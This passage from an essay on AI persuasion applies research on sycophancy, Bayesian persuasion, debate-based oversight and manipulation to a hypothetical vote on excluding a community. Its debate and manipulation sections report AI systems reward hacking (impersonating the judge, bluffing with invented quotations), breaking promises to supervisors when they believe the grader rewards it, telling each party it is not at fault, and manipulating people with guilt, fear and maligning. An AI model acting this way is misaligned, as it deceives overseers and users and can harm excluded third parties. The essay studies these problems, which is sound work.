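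Participants' public statements also didn't always change in line with their beliefs. In one of the experiments, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points when the AI argued against it, but rose by less than 9 points with every model when the AI argued for it. Yet with three of the four models, private belief had moved about as far in both directions. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation.

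Concern for reputation could favor either side in the settlement case, depending on which view is respectable. If defending C in public is embarrassing, the AI might privately persuade many delegates to side with C without changing many votes. A reversibility test there should therefore record delegates' private beliefs as well as their votes.

### Who chose the AI's side

In nearly all these experiments, the AI's side was assigned at random or by a fixed rule. If the AI instead formed its own view of C and then argued for it, its choice of side may be evidence about C.

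Suppose the AI is right about questions like this 80% of the time, always argues for what it believes, and has a 90% chance of convincing a delegate of either side. The probability that it argues against C and succeeds is 0.8 × 0.9 if C is intolerable and 0.2 × 0.9 if C is tolerable. The ratio is 4, so a credence of 0.3 that C is intolerable rises to about 0.63. That increase comes entirely from the AI's choice of side, so a one-word answer would justify the same increase as the argument. A delegate who reasons this way is deferring to the AI and needs grounds for believing it is right 80% of the time, which nobody has for moral questions.

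The side an AI chooses means even less if it depends on who is asking. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave chatbots 1,000 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. Each was told once from each party's point of view, and the chatbots were asked whether the person telling the story was at fault. In one, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks about the same evening. In the consumer apps, Gemini 3 Flash told both parties that they weren't at fault in about 21% of the conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 38%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 43% and ChatGPT-5.3 in 45%. The forum's users had blamed one of the two parties in each conflict.

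A delegate could do something similar by asking about C first as one of its critics and then as a parent who lives there. If the AI's verdict changes, it depends more on who is asking than on what C is like.

An AI might also decline to argue the other side. When researchers in the conspiracy experiments told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average. That behavior is welcome, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 couldn't have made a persuasive case. An AI that won't defend C might be declining because the case for C is weak, or because its developer trained it to avoid defending unpopular groups. The test needs a version of the AI that tries equally hard on both sides.

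### When it doesn't matter who is arguing

The main objection to the test is that an argument is more than a signal from the speaker, because people can check it. Suppose an AI says that 391 isn't a prime number because it equals 17 × 23. The same AI might also be able to persuade many people that 391 *is* prime. But anyone who has done the multiplication can ignore that, because their belief no longer depends on the AI. In probability terms, checking the argument *screens off* the speaker, meaning that once someone knows the steps are correct, the speaker's skill and motives are no further evidence about the conclusion.

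The same formula applies when the evidence is "I checked every step and found no mistake" rather than "the AI convinced me". Suppose a delegate would find no mistake 90% of the time if the claim is true, and 2% of the time if it is false, because they occasionally miss an error. The likelihood ratio is then 45, which would raise a credence of 0.3 to about 0.95. The AI's ability to persuade other people of the opposite doesn't affect this calculation.

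The 2% is the delegate's error rate on ordinary arguments, and it could be far too low for an AI's arguments. An AI that can search through thousands of flawed arguments will pick one whose flaw is especially hard to spot. This is one reason some people refuse to change their beliefs at all in response to clever arguments.

The quiz experiment suggests that people can do some of this checking. Over the ten questions, Claude's success at arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while its success with right answers didn't fall significantly. Some quiz takers kept a correct answer with at least 80% confidence while Claude argued against it. They followed its advice 72.6% of the time before this and 60.5% afterwards. Liu and colleagues interpret this as people learning to discount an unreliable source. They could learn this because they sometimes knew the answer.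 A delegate could likewise test the AI on the claims about C that they can verify.

### What a delegate can check in the case against C

A real case against C would mix claims that a delegate can check with judgments that they can't. It might include the following steps.

| Step in the argument | What a delegate can check | What checking leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who grew up in C are less happy than their neighbors. | Who answered the survey, what it asked, and whether other records agree | Whether the AI left out other evidence |
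| C's young children can't freely accept suffering. | What children understand at each age | How much understanding free acceptance requires |
| Anyone who would remove a child from a cruel home can't consistently tolerate C. | Whether the two cases differ in a way that matters to the delegate | Which of the two judgments to give up |
| With whole star systems, C would raise billions more children this way. | C's plans and its past growth | How far to trust a forecast over centuries |
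| The harm outweighs C's claim to live as it chooses, and only exclusion would prevent it. | Whether something milder, such as a right for children to leave, would work | How much weight each consideration deserves |

The first step is mostly factual, so once a delegate has examined the survey, it hardly matters that the AI could have argued the opposite.

We can also check for consistency, but, as with Dickens's proofs, finding an inconsistency doesn't settle how to resolve it. If a delegate condemns C but accepts religious fasting for 12-year-olds, the AI could use that to argue either against the fasting or for C, and it would use its persuasive skill to support whichever it chose.

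Weighing values is the hardest part to check, and an AI can influence it with little lying. Teng and colleagues instructed their chatbot to make people stricter by bringing up foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and the duties of a person's role, and to make them more lenient by bringing up motives, pressure from the situation and the chance to put things right. All of these are relevant to whether an act is wrong, and to C. A delegate can't calculate whether irreversible harm to some children should count for more than the parents' sincere good intentions.

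The reversibility test is most useful when a delegate weighs whether a harm is too great to tolerate, because the delegate has no independent way to check that step. A delegate who thinks carefully about C's children may simply see that the harm is too great, much as a person can see that cruelty is wrong without deriving it from anything. But if the same delegate would have seen just as clearly that C is tolerable after an hour of hearing about motives and remedies, the delegate can't use that clarity to tell which judgment is correct.

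One calculation can include both kinds of step. Suppose a delegate thinks there is a 40% chance that most people who grow up in C are miserable as adults. If they are, the delegate's credence that C is intolerable would be 0.6, and if not, 0.1. The overall credence is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3. Now the AI produces records showing that most are miserable, and the delegate confirms this independently. The credence should rise to 0.6, even if the AI could have convinced almost anyone of the opposite.

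The AI then spends another hour arguing that this misery outweighs everything that can be said for C, and the delegate ends up nearly certain. If the AI could have made an equally convincing case that it doesn't, the ratio for that hour is 1 and the delegate's credence should go back to 0.6. If the ratio is 1.5, the credence should be about 0.69.

The delegate's move from 0.3 to 0.6 was justified because they checked the records. Someone who could have checked them but took the AI's word relies on the AI as much as someone who couldn't, and the reversibility test applies to their entire change of mind. Even the careful delegate checked only the evidence that the AI chose to bring up.

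## Hearing an equally strong case for the other side

An AI can influence a verdict without saying anything false, by choosing which facts people see. Economists have worked out the most a persuader can gain from this, even when the listener reasons perfectly. The delegates can compare an AI's success with that limit.

### The honest prosecutor

The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a defendant is guilty, and will convict if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must report the results in full.

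With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With one that always reveals the truth, the judge convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant it points to then has a 30/60 = 0.5 probability of being guilty, which is just enough to convict. The judge convicts 60 of the 100 while knowing that only 30 are guilty.

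The judge reasons correctly and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions. Yet the investigation doesn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. The judge is right about 70 defendants out of 100, the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone. The only change is that the 30 mistakes are now wrongful convictions instead of wrongful acquittals.

An AI could do something similar by choosing how to study C. Interviews with people who have left would reveal a lot of misery if C's upbringing ruins most lives, but they might do so even if it doesn't, because unhappy people are the most likely to leave.

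The prosecutor can't hide a result, but an AI that has read everything about C can choose what to mention. The best defense is to be suspicious of gaps. If a delegate knows that the AI has studied all 50 of C's schools and it describes only the four worst, the delegate should assume that the other 46 would help C. In theory, enough suspicion leads speakers to disclose everything. A speaker whose evidence is better than the listener would otherwise assume gains by showing it. The listener then assumes even worse of speakers who stay silent, so more of them gain by speaking, until only those with the worst possible evidence have nothing to gain. Hagenbach and Saucet, who study this kind of disclosure, stress that it works only if listeners are suspicious of gaps.

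Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, shows that listeners who expect a speaker to have more evidence should be more suspicious of an incomplete account. If a critic of C never mentions the remote settlements, delegates should hold the omission against an AI more than against a human, because the AI has probably heard of the settlements and the human may not have.

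### A ceiling on honest persuasion

The prosecutor couldn't have won more than 60% of cases, and a similar limit applies to any persuader whose listeners are rational. Consider many comparable questions, and let p be the share in which the persuader's claim is true. The listeners start with credence p in each claim. Write P(s) for the probability that they see a particular body of evidence s. Averaging their final credence over everything they might see gives

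Σ P(s) × P(claim | s) = Σ P(claim and s) = P(claim) = p

So their average final credence equals their starting credence, whatever the persuader decides to show them. Now let q be the share of cases in which they end up with a credence of at least t. Those cases contribute at least q × t to the average, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero. So q × t can't be more than p, which means

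q ≤ p / t

The table applies this to 100 questions on which listeners start at 0.3. The last column assumes the persuader does as well as the ceiling allows.

| Credence needed to condemn | Most cases the persuader can win | False claims among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 33.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.95 | 31.6 | 1.6 |

A high standard of proof therefore protects strongly against selective evidence. If delegates condemn communities that seem as likely as not to be intolerable, a clever AI can get them to condemn 30 tolerable ones in every 100 cases. If delegates wait until they are 90% sure, it can get them to condemn about three.

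The ceiling applies across questions rather than across people, so one landslide doesn't show that the listeners reasoned badly. The delegates may all have seen the same evidence and crossed the threshold together, and 920 votes against C are compatible with every delegate reasoning perfectly. A long record is better evidence. Suppose an AI argues 20 unrelated questions, the listeners start at 0.3 on each, and it brings them to 0.5 or more on 18. A persuader working right at the ceiling would do that well only about 0.4% of the time. If an AI regularly beats the ceiling and its listeners' starting credences were accurate, the listeners are not updating rationally.

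That condition matters because if listeners give each claim a 0.3 probability but 80% of the claims are true, an AI that simply shows them the truth will convince them 80% of the time. Someone in 1700 who argued that slavery, judicial torture and the burning of heretics were all intolerable might have faced listeners with low starting credences. Winning every argument would have shown that the mistake was in those credences rather than in the listeners' reasoning. As *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) notes, the judge in the original example is experienced and knows how many defendants are guilty. But nobody knows what share of verdicts like the one against C are true, or even which verdicts are comparable.

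Combining the ceiling with the reversibility test partly solves this problem. An AI arguing for a set of claims can bring rational listeners to a credence of t in at most p/t of cases, and an AI arguing against them can bring listeners to a credence of t that they are false in at most (1 − p)/t. These rates add up to at most 1/t, so the test doesn't require knowing p. For t = 0.9, the limit is 111%. If an AI makes listeners 90% sure in 80% of cases whichever side it takes, the rates add up to 160%, far more than accurate starting credences and good reasoning could produce.

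### When opposing advocates bring out the truth

One remedy for selective evidence is to let someone argue the other side. A defense lawyer who could order a test to separate the 30 innocent defendants from the 30 guilty ones would do so, and the prosecutor's convictions would fall from 60 to 30.

How much it helps to hear an equally strong opposing case depends on the listener as well as the advocates. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows what evidence might exist and what the speaker wants may not need competing advocates at all, because they can assume that whatever the speaker leaves out would hurt the speaker's case. Competition is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed decision-maker, but it can be if the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed. In the most favorable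 case, whatever the truth is, some advocate wants it known and can prove it.

Competition can also make people less informed. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) gives the example of two companies that each sell a drug with a 20% chance of working for any given customer. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy one only if it is more likely than not to work. Each company can either keep quiet or let customers find out whether its drug works for them.

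If both companies keep their test results quiet, each sells to 25% of customers. If only one reveals its results, it sells to 20% and its rival to 40%, because customers who learn that the first drug won't help them turn to the other. If both reveal, each sells to 34%. Each company sells more by keeping quiet, whatever the other does, so customers learn nothing. They would learn everything if each company could also test its rival's drug, because each would want to publish the other's failures.

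Gentzkow and Kamenica derive a general condition from this. Competition is guaranteed not to leave people less informed than collusion would, whatever the advocates want, only if each advocate alone could reveal anything that all of them could reveal together. In the settlement case, C's advocate would need access to the critics' surveys, and the critics would need access to C's schools. The condition would fail if an advocate could show delegates only C's own records.

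The theory also assumes that nobody can drown out an opponent with useless messages, which is questionable for an AI that can make 37 factual claims in 14 minutes. And it assumes that the advocates present their evidence simultaneously. Li and Norman's *Sequential persuasion* shows that taking turns never reveals more than presenting simultaneously, and always reveals less when there are only two possible answers, as with whether C is intolerable. So each side should have to submit its evidence before seeing the other's.

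### AI systems as the advocates

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using debate between AIs to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge picks a winner. Each AI can win only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

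Debate could let a judge settle a question that is far too big to check directly. Suppose an AI called Alice says how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then divides that half in two, Bob chooses again, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

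Experiments with written arguments have had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes two from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who couldn't see the text a question was about, but Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit when the judges could see everything. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacks. This is encouraging for the delegates, who know little about C.

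Elasky and colleagues had one AI propose solutions to programming and logic problems, a second AI criticize them, and a weaker AI judge them. Adding the critic made the judge's verdicts clearly more accurate for three of the five combinations of models but made no difference for the other two. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion without checking it. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals added nothing measurable.

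Human judges have done better with debate than with one-sided advice. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging disputed factual claims were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, and fewer people abandoned correct beliefs after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 507 people about unfamiliar scientific topics, such as the safety of mirror-image life. The share with the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single Claude that argued for one answer.

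This result is weaker support for debate than it first appears. The debate group started below 50%, so random guessing would have improved its score. The groups finished about nine points apart, which could be chance with roughly 100 people in each. Even after hearing both sides, more than 40% of people chose the wrong answer from two options.

Delegates' own AI assistants might not judge a debate any better. When Carro and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after it read the debates, although this too could be chance. The other commercial models improved or stayed about the same. All three small open-source models became less accurate, but only the drop for Google's Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was too large to attribute to chance.

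Two advocates with the same facts can still be unevenly matched. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AIs debate who was guilty in detective stories and told them to stick to the facts. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, length or logical fallacies, or to exploit first impressions. This moved the verdicts of 369 human judges 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The typical effect of such tricks may be smaller, because the researchers kept only rewritten speeches that had swayed at least one AI judge.

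### Training advocates to please the judge

Developers could use the judge's verdicts to train the debaters as well as to settle the question. The training would then reward whatever the judge likes, which is the problem Dickens described for AI-written philosophy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured this in mathematics, where they could check the answers. They trained a model to solve problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or a critic.

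The researchers then trained the same model to also play a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge that solutions were wrong. The impersonation did not develop, and accuracy stayed close to its peak. But this worked only when they limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge favored length. When the researchers weakened the judge, even a critic with a word limit learned to bluff, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem.

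Training can also make a model's behavior depend on what it believes its grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents implying that its grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another copy on documents implying the reverse. Each copy then faced a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

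The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. These were coding tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about moral argument. But an AI trained on people's ratings of its arguments about communities like C could also learn to give the raters what they want. Kenton and colleagues noticed the problem in mathematics because they could see accuracy falling, but on moral questions the developers would see only the ratings going up.

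### What carries over to moral questions

Debate should help most with the factual part of the case against C. In the earlier example of an honest survey that missed the happiest adults, C's advocate would have had a strong reason to find them. An advocate can also point out that a survey asked leading questions, or that the critics' own children are no happier.

The rest of the case is harder because the debate may never reach a claim the judge can check. Alice and Bob end up disagreeing only about whether a single number is prime, but a debate about C might end in a disagreement about how to weigh harms against intentions, which no further step would settle. Kenton and colleagues warn that where there is no objective answer, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from reasoning that merely seems plausible. The same is probably true of human judges.

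Moral questions have no answer key, so researchers can only check whether verdicts stay the same when the advocates swap sides or a different AI is used. A stable verdict is better than one that depends on who spoke last. But it could still be wrong, because every version of the debate might appeal to the same prejudice.

It isn't obvious what makes two cases equally strong, but a better standard than moving people equally far is that both advocates have the same skill, time and access to evidence, and try equally hard. To make both cases move people equally far, the organizers would have to weaken the better side or let the worse side cheat, and the delegates would learn nothing from the debate.

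Using the same AI on both sides doesn't guarantee equally strong cases. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that AI debaters argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. If the AI already thinks C is intolerable, it may defend C less persuasively. The delegates could then mistake the AI's prior opinion for the result of a fair contest.

### What both advocates might miss

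Two copies of one AI may also overlook the same thing. Suppose each advocate has a 10% chance of missing a decisive consideration. If their oversights are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time, but if they always have the same oversights, both will miss it 10% of the time, as often as one advocate alone. *SLMJury* (2026) gives indirect evidence that different AIs can have similar blind spots. The best panel of three small models correctly judged whether answers were right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model, because the top models made mostly the same mistakes. Advocates from different developers might help a little. Letting people from C speak for themselves would probably help more, since they may know things that aren't in any AI's training data.

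A false case may also be too complicated for an honest opponent to expose, which researchers call the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose the AI's forecast of C's growth has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. C's advocate may be sure there is a mistake, because the conclusion contradicts everything else known about C, but still be unable to find it. In the original debate proposal, failing to refute an argument counts as good evidence that the argument is right, so here it would count against the side that is telling the truth.

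Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) made some theoretical progress in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They designed forms of debate in which an honest AI can always win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with vastly more. Elasky and colleagues mention a 2025 successor that addresses tangled arguments. But these results concern computations with definite answers, and nobody has shown how to break a judgment about C's way of life into steps that have them.

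### When people become afraid to listen

If everyone has a superhumanly persuasive AI, people may come to see hearing the other side as dangerous. Suppose each delegate's assistant answers every argument with the most convincing reply it can find. A friend with a thoughtful point about C might keep it to themselves, expecting the assistant to turn the delegate against it. Delegates might also stop listening to strangers, since any of them could be repeating an argument that an AI had optimized to persuade. An AI could probably make a strong-sounding case against almost any moral view, so if assistants instead only warned delegates that a strong opposing case exists, the warning would appear all the time and carry no information.

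One drawback of refusing to listen is that it leaves people with whatever views they already hold. This is worst for communities like C, which need a hearing to overcome existing dislike. A perfectly rational listener with accurate starting credences would also gain nothing by refusing, because free evidence can't make such a listener's decisions worse on average by the listener's own standards. Even the scheming prosecutor left the judge with as many correct verdicts as before.

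Real delegates have no such guarantee, because an AI can exploit their mistakes as well as choose what evidence they see. But they could limit how much each advocate may say, as Kenton and colleagues did with their critic, or take the arguments in writing and allow a week to check them. Such limits would sometimes exclude a subtle point that needed more room, but C's advocate would still be heard.

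## Checking whether the means were manipulative

Even with limits on how the advocates argue, someone still has to find out whether the AI won its 920 votes by acceptable means.

Suppose three AIs could each have won those 920 votes. The *lying AI* makes up records showing that C locks away children who complain. The *selective AI* says nothing false, but picks the most revolting true stories and photographs it can find and shows them minutes before the vote, because it expects the disgust to fade overnight. The *honest AI* gives the best argument it has, volunteers the evidence on the other side and answers every question, and does all this far better than any human could. Most people would say that the lying AI manipulated the delegates and the honest AI didn't. It is hard to define manipulation in a way that explains both judgments and also settles the case of the selective AI.

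### Five accounts and their counterexamples

On one account, manipulation *bypasses reason*, meaning that it influences people without engaging their ability to deliberate, as subliminal advertising supposedly does. Guilt trips are the usual counterexample, because they are a textbook form of manipulation, yet someone who gives in to one has deliberated and weighed their guilt. Widening the account to cover every non-rational influence would wrongly count graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for a job interview as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes several attempts at a middle course, such as Moti Gorin's proposal that manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons. These proposals still have to specify which reasons count.

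The most influential account, according to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, is that manipulation is a kind of trickery. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the decision. The test is whether persuaders are trying to produce a state of mind that they themselves would regard as a mistake. Iago meets this test because he tries to make Othello jealous while knowing that Othello has no reason to be. Nagging also seems manipulative, but a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone doesn't meet the test, because the teenager thinks the parent would be right to buy it.

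*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers. Influence counts as hidden if the person is unaware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Anne Barnhill's story of Janice is a well-known counterexample to the requirement that manipulation be hidden. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that she will make her parents sick with fear. He openly tries to make her feel guilty, and she cancels the trip.

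Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, adds a more general objection to the view that manipulation has to be hidden. On that view, a car dealer who plays on a buyer's pride would stop being manipulative as soon as the buyer noticed, so whether the dealer manipulated anyone would depend on how alert the buyer was. Governments might also conclude that they should teach the public to spot tricks instead of restraining the people who use them.

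Guilt trips and nagging suggest that manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug without being convinced, because the doctor will obviously be upset by a refusal. The test is whether the persuader attaches a penalty to saying no. Iago is a counterexample, because he manipulates Othello by deceiving him, not by threatening him. Most philosophers who discuss pressure therefore treat it as only one kind of manipulation.

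*Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) argues that the trickery and pressure accounts each identify only some of the clear cases of manipulation. In a 2025 book, Noggle tries to unite the two accounts by treating both trickery and pressure as ways of getting people to make mistakes. Trickery makes people believe or feel something mistaken, and pressure makes them act against their own better judgment. It isn't clear that pressure always works this way, since a parent whose child keeps pressing for a phone might reasonably decide that some peace and quiet is worth the price.

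Klenk's own account depends on what the persuader cares about. Someone acts manipulatively if they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method, and don't care whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for it. The test is whether they would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk originally called this carelessness but later renamed it *indifference* because, as *Rethinking Manipulation* explains, the first name suggested someone lazy, and many manipulators plan with great care.

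Klenk's account covers both Iago and Janice's father, but it also covers many other cases. Klenk accepts that parents manipulate children who are too young to grasp reasons, and suspects that this is often permissible. The job applicant's smart clothes would seem to count as manipulation too. Klenk can accept these results because, on this account, calling something manipulation doesn't imply that it is wrong.

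### Applying the accounts to the vote

The table shows whether each account would count each AI as manipulating the delegates.

| Account | Lying AI | Selective AI | Honest AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Not strictly | Only if disgust replaces thought | No |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Yes | Only if it thinks the disgust is excessive | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes | Yes, unless it explains its timing | Probably not |
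| Pressure | No | Only if it shames anyone who defends C | No |
| Indifference | Yes | Yes | Only if it didn't care whether its arguments revealed real reasons |

The lying AI doesn't strictly bypass reason, since delegates who believe its records may reason well from them. This is a good reason not to rely on the bypassing account alone.

The trickery account has trouble classifying the selective AI as manipulative. If that AI sincerely thinks C deserves as much disgust as the delegates end up feeling, it isn't trying to cause what it sees as a mistake, however carefully it timed the photographs. Some philosophers ask instead whether the feeling really is excessive, whatever the persuader thinks. That test is little use for checking the vote, because how much disgust C deserves is part of what the delegates were trying to decide. C's defenders would find manipulation where its critics found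 none.

The accounts also disagree about honest AIs. Two AIs could say exactly the same honest things to the delegates, one because they are the best reasons it knows, and the other because its developer rewarded it for every changed vote and sound arguments happened to work best on this audience. On Klenk's account, only the second AI acted manipulatively, and no transcript could reveal the difference. An investigator would have to look at how the developer trained an AI, or give it a case in which a misleading argument works better than a sound one and see which it uses.

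Philosophers disagree about whether software can manipulate anyone if it has no intentions. An algorithm that tries thousands of messages and keeps whichever ones change the most votes could end up using guilt and fear without anyone planning it. Klenk's account handles this case fairly well, since a developer who never checks how the algorithm gets its results is indifferent in Klenk's sense. In the draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna similarly treats AI as a tool of persuasion and looks for the intentions in whoever deploys it.

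Klenk also separates acting manipulatively from being manipulated, and defines only the first. A delegate who has checked the AI's records can rely on them even if the AI didn't care whether its arguments were sound. An AI that was trying hard to be fair might still leave a delegate with a badly distorted picture. So a finding that the AI acted manipulatively counts against the AI, but anyone judging the 920 votes also needs to know what the delegates relied on.

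Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen both argue that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions covers everything people call manipulation. Barnhill suggests that in practice it is often better to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence of that kind is a problem. An investigator could do this without choosing between the accounts, by asking whether the AI said anything false, hid its aims, exploited private griefs or made delegates feel ashamed to disagree. The selective AI's timing would then need to be justified whether or not it counts as manipulation.

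### What Google DeepMind measured

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested how often Google's own Gemini 3 Pro uses manipulative techniques and how much it changes people. Their definition of manipulation is close to the working definition, but adds that the persuader must deliberately bypass or weaken the person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

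They also distinguish two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is the wrong of trying to subvert someone's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. *Outcome harm* occurs if the attempt succeeds and the change is bad for the person. They assessed process harm by counting manipulative techniques in the AI's replies, and outcome harm by measuring changes in beliefs and behavior, although ordinary persuasion could also cause those changes.

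The nine studies had 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between two invented investment funds, or a choice between two invented food supplements. About a third read cards that favored one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. For half of this group, the researchers told Gemini to use specific manipulative techniques, and for the other half they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants gave their views again and could act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

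An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency, and "othering and maligning" (portraying some group as alien and bad). It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the researchers had asked for these techniques and in 8.8% when they hadn't.

Using the techniques more than three times as often made little difference to the results. On public policy, both versions of Gemini beat the cards on most measures, but neither did detectably better than the other. On investments, the version with manipulative instructions more often strengthened the view a person already leaned toward, but it was no better at getting people to switch sides or stake their bonus. On health, it got more people to switch sides, while the version without those instructions strengthened people's existing views less often than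 the cards did, perhaps because its safeguards made it repetitive and dull.

People were less likely to move toward Gemini's side when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it had made them doubt their surroundings or maligned others. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting. But the result for maligning is worrying for C, since a campaign to exclude a community gives an AI ample opportunity to malign that community.

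Results for participants in India also differed significantly from results for those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. An AI that seems harmless when British volunteers test it might therefore affect delegates from other countries quite differently.

The study can't show how much manipulation adds to fully honest persuasion, because Gemini had a hidden goal in both versions. On the hidden-influence account, Gemini was manipulating people even in the 91.2% of replies where the judge found none of the eight techniques. The list of techniques also leaves out plain lies and selective truths. The lying AI could calmly invent a survey about C's children and score zero, so a low count wouldn't show that an AI hadn't manipulated the delegates.

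The definition of outcome harm also fits the settlement case badly. Akbulut and colleagues count an outcome as harmful if it is bad for the person whose mind the AI changed. If the delegates exclude C by mistake, they lose nothing and may divide C's share among themselves. C's members are harmed, and the AI may never have spoken to any of them.

### What the rules forbid

The EU's AI Act does take harm to other people into account. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if the techniques impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm to them or someone else. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 allow for lawful persuasion, which they describe as transparent and respectful of people's autonomy.

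If this law governed the vote, the lying AI would be the easiest to condemn, provided its false records had changed delegates' votes. The honest AI would not be condemned. The selective AI would be harder to condemn than the lying one, because someone would have to show that a few minutes of true photographs had impaired the delegates' judgment.

AI companies' rules for their models don't depend on proof of harm. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) asks Claude to be helpful while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". It tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and to appeal to emotions only when this is accurate and relevant. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes the constitution's explanation that honesty matters even more for an AI than for a person because, as AIs become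 more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them.

The constitution also contains a disclosure test. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. The selective AI would do badly on this test. If it told the delegates that it had saved the photographs for the last few minutes because they would have calmed down by morning, many would want to postpone the vote.

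The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* commits the company not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. Read literally, the ban on "exclusion" might rule out even an honest campaign to deny C its share. In a summary of the document, OpenAI says that its models should avoid "steering users with an agenda" and should be objective by default. This is stricter than most of the philosophical accounts, because an honest AI that set out to turn the delegates against C would have an agenda, however good its arguments were. But OpenAI also says in the summary that users and developers can override most of the guidelines, so the rule might not stop an AI from making a one-sided case to delegates who had asked to hear one.

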